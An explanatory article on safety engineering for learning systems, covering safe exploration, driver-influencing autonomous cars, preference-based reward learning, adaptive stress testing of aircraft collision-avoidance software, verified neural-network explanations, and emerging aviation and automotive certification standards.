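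Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the system has to try actions before it knows their effects. *Safe exploration* means limiting the harm it can do while it learns. Many methods give the system a penalty for dangerous behavior, separate from its reward, and train it to keep the total penalty low. This can make accidents rare, but one could still happen in any particular run.

A filter can be stricter if it begins with pessimistic assumptions. Suppose engineers initially allow for gusts of 0.5. At position 0.8, the learner may steer outward by at most 0.1. If measurements later support a gust limit of 0.2, the filter can allow up to 0.4. But measurements from a month of calm weather may not justify the lower limit, because they are poor evidence about storms. Several professors at the center work on these methods, and its prospectus lists Somil Bansal for safety filters and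 Emma Brunskill for reinforcement learning with safety constraints.

### Cars that influence drivers

On a road, much of the uncertainty comes from other people. The most cautious choice an engineer can make is to treat a nearby driver like the wind, as a disturbance that may do anything within physical limits. But a car that allows for every possible move by every driver may wait a very long time to merge. Drivers also react to what the car does, unlike the wind.

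Sadigh built on this as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) model the driver as approximately maximizing a reward function. Sadigh explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that this function is a weighted sum of features the researchers choose, such as distances to other cars and lane edges. They estimate the weights from people's driving in a simulator. The car then plans as the leader in a leader–follower game. For each plan it considers, it predicts the driver's best response and selects the plan whose predicted outcome is best by its own reward function.

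The resulting cars merge in front of a driver to make the driver slow down, or block two lanes so that the driver moves to a third. At an intersection, a car backs up slightly to get the driver to go first. Nobody programmed these maneuvers as signals. In her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) reports that significantly more people in a driving simulator crossed the intersection first when the car was trying to get them to than in the baseline condition. She notes that the simulator was simple and that the method handled only one human driver at a time.

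Drivers also differ, so Sadigh had the car estimate whether a particular driver was paying attention. The car's objective included a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, which led it to edge into the driver's lane and observe the response. Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part, sometimes concentrating on the road and sometimes playing a phone game. The car identified their state more accurately when it probed this way than when it only watched.

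The test is most dangerous with the drivers it is meant to detect, because a distracted driver may not react, so Sadigh kept collision avoidance in the car's objective. But this objective trades off the risk of a collision against the value of information, and she set the balance by experiment. A safety filter could reject any probe that is safe only if the other driver responds.

### Learning a reward function from comparisons

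A car or robot also needs a reward function of its own, which its owner may find hard to supply. Few people can steer a many-jointed robot arm through a good demonstration or score its movements. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead ask people which of two motions they prefer.

Let φA and φB be the lists of features of motions A and B, and let w now stand for the unknown weights (no longer the wind). A standard formula for the answer is

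P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·(φA − φB))).

If the two motions are equally good, the probability is 50%. As A's advantage grows, it approaches 100%.

Suppose there are two features, distance from other cars and speed, and two hypotheses about a passenger. The cautious passenger has weights (2, 1) and the hurried one (1, 2). Ride A keeps one unit more distance and ride B is one unit faster, so φA − φB = (1, −1). The weighted difference is 1 for the cautious passenger and −1 for the hurried one, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27% for choosing A. If both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand and the passenger chooses A, the probability of "cautious" rises to

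(0.5 × 0.73)/(0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 73%.

A second choice of the same kind raises it to 88%.

How much we learn from an answer depends heavily on the question. If ride A were better by one unit on both features, both passengers would choose it with 95% probability, so the answer wouldn't help us tell which of them was in the car. In practice, the possible weights form a continuous region in space, and each answer makes part of it less plausible. Sadigh and colleagues look for the question they expect to remove the most volume from this region, and they generate the two motions from scratch rather than choosing them from a stored collection.

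In their 2017 simulated driving experiments, this method approached the correct reward function faster than methods that did not select their questions or did not generate new motions. They then ran a study with real users. An answer to an A-or-B question carries at most one bit of information, however well the question is chosen. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). Demonstrations contain more information but are often of poor quality in robotics.

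People do not always answer consistently, and the formula allows for this by never treating an answer as certain. If the passenger in the example chooses A and then, in an identical comparison, B, the probability of "cautious" returns to 50%. Consistent mistakes do more harm. Suppose a hurried passenger always chooses A because it looks smoother on the screen. After ten such answers, the odds in favor of "cautious" are about 22,000 to 1, and more questions of the same kind only increase the error.

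The features in this example omit something important, smoothness, so two rides that differ only in smoothness have φA − φB = 0. The formula predicts an even split whatever the weights are, and no number of answers can correct it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, by Biyik, Huynh and colleagues including Kochenderfer and Sadigh, replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible statistical model. This helps when the right features combine in an unexpected way, for instance if extra speed is welcome only up to a point, but it cannot recover information that the features never contained.

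Bajcsy and Fisac suggest limiting the damage by putting preferences in the objective, which the system tries to maximize, and critical needs in constraints, which it must always satisfy. If a car wrongly infers that its owner likes speed, the ride will be unpleasant, but the filter will still keep the car from hitting anyone. The constraints must be right for this to work, so engineers still have to write formal specifications.

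### When the model of the driver is wrong

An error in the model of another driver is more dangerous than an error about a passenger's taste, because the car may rely on that driver to brake. In her dissertation, Sadigh calculated how large such an error must be to cause a collision. She assumed that the driver's true reward for any course of action differs from the learned one by less than δ. The model may then overrate one action and underrate another, each by almost δ, so the driver's real choice can score up to 2δ below the predicted one in the model. Her program searches all actions within that margin for the one worst for the car.

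In a lane change, the car stayed safe until the error δ reached 0.11. At an intersection, an error of 0.025 broke the safety requirement. To estimate the actual error, Sadigh asked a person to compare 100 pairs of motions and calculated a bound of 0.1, at a confidence level she chose. With that bound, the lane change narrowly met the safety requirement and the intersection did not. The estimate is itself uncertain, because the motions a person prefers in a comparison may differ from how that person drives.

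A more cautious system would not rely on the prediction for safety. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a system should be able to stay safe for any conceivable human behavior, including suitably pessimistic cases. A car could still use a learned model to decide when a merge is likely to go smoothly, but its filter would allow the merge only if the car could escape a collision even if the other driver failed to brake. The car would lose some of the efficiency that Sadigh's cars gained by influencing people, and how much it lost would depend on which behaviors count as conceivable. If they include a driver suddenly swerving across two lanes, the car can hardly share a road with anyone, so engineers have to state which behaviors the guarantee covers.

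Bajcsy and Fisac want to extend safety filters to chatbots. In their example, a child asks for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests putting a bowl in the microwave. The advice is dangerous if the child picks a metal bowl, so the filter should change it to specify a microwave-safe one. Filtering a chatbot's advice is harder than filtering a car's actions because the laws of motion limit what another driver can do in the next second, but no comparable equation limits how a child may respond to a sentence. They propose using generative AI to simulate people's responses, but acknowledge that it remains an open problem to make these simulations pessimistic enough for safety without making the system too cautious to be useful.

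## Gathering the evidence for release: stress tests, explanations and certification

### Why clean runs prove little

Verifiers and barrier certificates work on small networks and fairly simple equations of motion. For a complete car or airliner, engineers usually have to rely on simulation.

A simulated system with failure rate p has a probability of (1 − p)ᴺ of completing N independent runs without a failure. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/N, so after N clean runs engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/N. A bound of one in a thousand requires about three thousand clean runs, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. At ten seconds per run, three million runs take almost a year on one processor, and engineers have to repeat them if the software changes.

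Aviation authorities simulate on this scale. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites results from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for nearly six million simulated encounters between aircraft. About 1.7 encounters in 10,000 ended in a near mid-air collision with ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, compared with 2.2 with the older system, TCAS. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. But nothing goes wrong in nearly all randomly sampled encounters, so random sampling is a slow way to find out how a new prototype fails.

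### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. The learner controls the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the maneuvers of other pilots, and earns a reward for making the system fail in a likely way. Each run goes as follows:

1. The learner picks a disturbance.
2. The simulator moves the system and its surroundings forward one step. The learner's reward for the step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
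3. These two steps repeat until the system fails or time runs out. A failure earns a fixed bonus. Otherwise the learner pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, for example how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.

Over many runs, the learner shifts toward choices that led to higher totals. The miss distance guides it before it has found any failure. Once it has found some, the sum of the logarithms ranks them by probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

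The example vehicle halves its distance from the lane's center at each step before any gust pushes it, and it fails beyond a distance of 1. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of a gust of 0.6 to the right, a one-in-10,000 chance of a gust of 1.1, and no gust otherwise. From the center, a single gust of 1.1 causes a failure. So do three gusts of 0.6 in a row, which take the vehicle to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05. The three gusts have a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000, and the logarithms of their individual probabilities add up to −6.9. The logarithm of the single gust's probability is −9.2. The learner therefore settles on the three smaller gusts, which are ten times as likely.

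Lee and colleagues, including Kochenderfer, tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version designed to replace TCAS directly, while the FAA was still developing it. The FAA supplied a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see, so they had the learner choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator rather than disturbances directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the learner could replay them to return to a promising moment. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly extends the most rewarding sequences found so far but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

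The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 iterations for each, they found 25 near mid-air collisions. Plain random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an advisory, so one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. The three-aircraft search found a more basic fault. The systems agree in pairs on which aircraft climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three aircraft receive conflicting messages, then get the same instruction and gain no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, but finding it showed that the method can detect real design faults without access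 to the design.

A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. It searched from 2,700 starting situations and found 28 near mid-air collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. In some of the 28, ACAS X alerted the pilots later than TCAS did. Alerting later reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

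### From a likely failure to a failure rate

Finding failures in 18 of 100 encounters does not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time, because the learner picked disturbances to cause failures and the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to them. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the total probability of failure. They consider the third important for certification. The total probability can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. In the lane example, the most likely failure has a probability of one in 1,000, but the vehicle leaves its lane in about 10% of 100-step runs because the gusts can come at any time.

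*Importance sampling* estimates the total with far fewer runs. Engineers make dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation, then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose they want the failure rate over the first three steps and raise the chance of a moderate gust from 10% to 50%. Three moderate gusts in a row, which cause a failure, now occur in one run out of eight. Each of these failures counts as (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008 of a failure, so the estimate is 0.125 × 0.008 = 0.001, which is the correct probability of three moderate gusts. A thousand runs produce about 125 failures instead of about one.

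The strong gust adds another 0.0003 to the true rate. If the engineers leave it out of the altered simulation, their estimate stays at 0.001 no matter how many runs they do, and the results contain no sign of the error. Stress testing can suggest which disturbances to make more common, but any kind of failure the search misses is likely to be missing from the estimate too.

Few tools handled the harder tasks when Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) described the survey. Of the nine tools, one looked for the most likely failure, another estimated probabilities, and the rest only looked for any failure. Corso did not think testing whole systems this way was enough for formal approval. He saw more promise in testing parts such as the perception system separately and using what engineers learn about their failures to assess the whole. Kochenderfer and Corso have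 since written *Algorithms for Validation* with two colleagues, a textbook that covers all three tasks.

### When the simulator is wrong

Such an estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities in the simulator. If moderate gusts really occur in 20% of steps instead of 10%, three in a row are eight times as likely. Rare failures often need several unlikely events together, so small errors in the probability of each event can multiply into a large error in the estimate.

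The simulator that Lee and colleagues used had perfect sensors, and its pilots always obeyed an advisory after a fixed delay, so it could not produce a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the advisory. It also left out the traffic alerts that real pilots receive well before the first advisory, so it overstated how often a pilot would suddenly climb or dive toward a nearby aircraft. Designers who tuned ACAS X to prevent such cases would have given real pilots more unnecessary alerts.

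Better data can reduce these errors. The two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace, so their starting positions and maneuvers were fairly realistic. But radar records cannot show how pilots will respond to a system not yet in service. Engineers can replay a suspicious failure with more realistic models of pilots and sensors to see whether it still happens. This removes false alarms, but it doesn't find failures that the simulator never produced.

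### Explanations with and without guarantees

Testers who find a failure also want to know why the network gave that answer. A common method is a heat map, which colors each pixel of an image according to how much the output changes when that pixel changes.

Heat maps are quick to compute, but they can mislead. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two sensors reads above 0.5, and both read 1. Setting one sensor to 0 leaves the alarm on, because the other still triggers it. A heat map made by changing one input at a time therefore marks neither sensor as important, even though the alarm depends only on those two.

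Other methods pick out regions of an image that are supposed to be enough to determine the network's answer. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) tested a well-known method, Anchors, by keeping the chosen region and replacing the rest with parts of other images. After 1,000 replacements per image, only 15 of 100 explanations for traffic signs still held, and 37 of 100 for handwritten digits. In one case the region looked reasonable, but with a new background the network classified a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

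VeriX uses a verifier, Marabou, to find a set of inputs that explains a model's answer. If these inputs are held fixed, the answer provably stays the same as long as the others change by no more than a stated amount ε. VeriX goes through the inputs one by one, using Marabou to check whether the answer can change if the current input and all those already marked as free to vary change by up to ε. If Marabou proves that it can't, VeriX marks the input as free. Otherwise, VeriX adds the input to the explanation, and Marabou's counterexample shows one way to change the answer.

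In the alarm example with ε = 1, the first sensor becomes free because the second keeps the alarm on. The second sensor must then be part of the explanation, since the alarm would stop if both fell to 0. Checking the sensors in the opposite order would give an explanation containing only the first. Both explanations are correct and neither contains anything unnecessary, but the order determines which one the user sees. On images, the order also affects the size of the explanation. VeriX tries the least sensitive pixels first, and its explanations for handwritten digits averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 in random order.

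| Images | Change allowed in each pixel | Average explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5% | 181 pixels | 3 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 pixels | 14 minutes |

The new backgrounds in the Anchors test are much larger changes than those in the table, so the test does not compare the two methods on equal terms. The explanations also depend heavily on ε. When ε was 1%, the explanation for one handwritten "0" was empty, because no change that small could alter the answer. If ε is too large, the explanation can grow to cover most of the image.

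One network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the center of a taxiway. The explanations for its estimates included the painted lines, as expected, but also an area of bare pavement, apparently because the absence of a line there also helped indicate the aircraft's position.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) made the method faster by checking pixels in batches. The improvements cut the time needed to explain images of digits by up to 90%, and a better order for checking pixels cut the size of traffic-sign explanations by up to 38%. Wu, Li and colleagues also found that explanation size helps to identify wrong answers and unfamiliar images.

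Large networks remain difficult because the verifier often runs out of time, and VeriX must then add the pixel being checked to the explanation as a precaution. On a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, found that such an explanation covered much of the image of a handwritten digit. They therefore put the undecided pixels in a separate group, which left a small set of pixels that demonstrably matter. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, first shrink the network so that an explanation that suffices for the small version provably suffices for the original.

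### Fairness, diagnosis and repair

Proven explanations could also help with fairness, another of the agenda's transparency topics. Wu, Wu and Barrett give the example of a program that diagnoses skin conditions. An ordinary explanation might mention only the patient's lesions even though the diagnosis also depends on skin tone. If skin tone is a separate input, a VeriX explanation that leaves it out guarantees that changing skin tone within the stated range would not change this patient's diagnosis. The same change could still alter another patient's diagnosis, so an auditor would have to check many patients or prove the property for a range of them.

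The center's example of diagnosis and repair is its project on groups of images about which vision models disagree, which Stanford University calls "error pockets". Two pedestrian detectors might have the same average accuracy but often disagree about people carrying umbrellas. Engineers can then describe the fault in words and choose which images to add to the training data. The method can find disagreements without correct labels, but it cannot find errors that all the models share, and models trained on similar data may well share many.

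### What aviation regulators accept

Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, engineers trace requirements down to the source code and show that their tests exercise all of it. Neither step works well for a trained network. Nobody can say which requirement a particular weight implements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that measuring coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. The FAA also states, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that traditional design assurance is not enough for these systems.

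Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been working on a joint replacement for these steps since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report that a first ballot in 2025 produced about 1,800 comments and give June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

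The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first. It proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build these specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that it also published draft guidance in June 2026, which it says extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present. Until the rules are final, EASA can approve individual applications under special conditions.

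The FAA started with individual products. Collins Aerospace trained a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, and the FAA agreed on what evidence it would accept for this function. The company deliberately chose an easy case. Assurance levels for aviation software run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. This function was level D because the pilot makes the decision. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins.

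| Source of requirements | Evidence | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | Requirements for the learned component, data quality, records of training, tests of the trained model and of the version installed on the aircraft | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning, systems that learn in service, security, human factors |
| EASA's proposed specifications | Performance and robustness within a stated operating domain, representative data, explanations, a workable role for people | Reinforcement learning, generative AI, advanced automation |
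| FAA, case by case | Expected error and confidence in it, sensitivity to small input changes, coverage of the valid inputs by the data | Systems that learn in service, at least in the first approvals |

The first edition of ED-324 will not cover the docking controllers that Mandal and colleagues proved safe, because the controllers were trained with reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require. The draft does cover the kind of training used for the ACAS Xu networks, which learned from a table of correct answers, but it would still exclude these networks if a safety assessment put their function at level A or B.

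The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a network and includes too little on how to evaluate the finished product. This objection is reasonable because a well-documented process can still produce a network that fails in rare conditions. Verification and stress testing evaluate the finished product directly. A local robustness proof, for example, establishes how sensitive the network is to small changes in one input. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that formal methods and automatic test generation are being studied as ways to satisfy EASA. They also list heat maps among the methods that could meet EASA's demand for explanations, but a heat map provides no guarantee.

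In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification on AI safety in road vehicles. ISO can issue this type of document faster than a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. Manufacturers must build a safety argument from their requirements, data, tests and plans for monitoring cars on the road. The specification does not set acceptable error rates for components such as pedestrian detectors, so each manufacturer must choose and justify its own.
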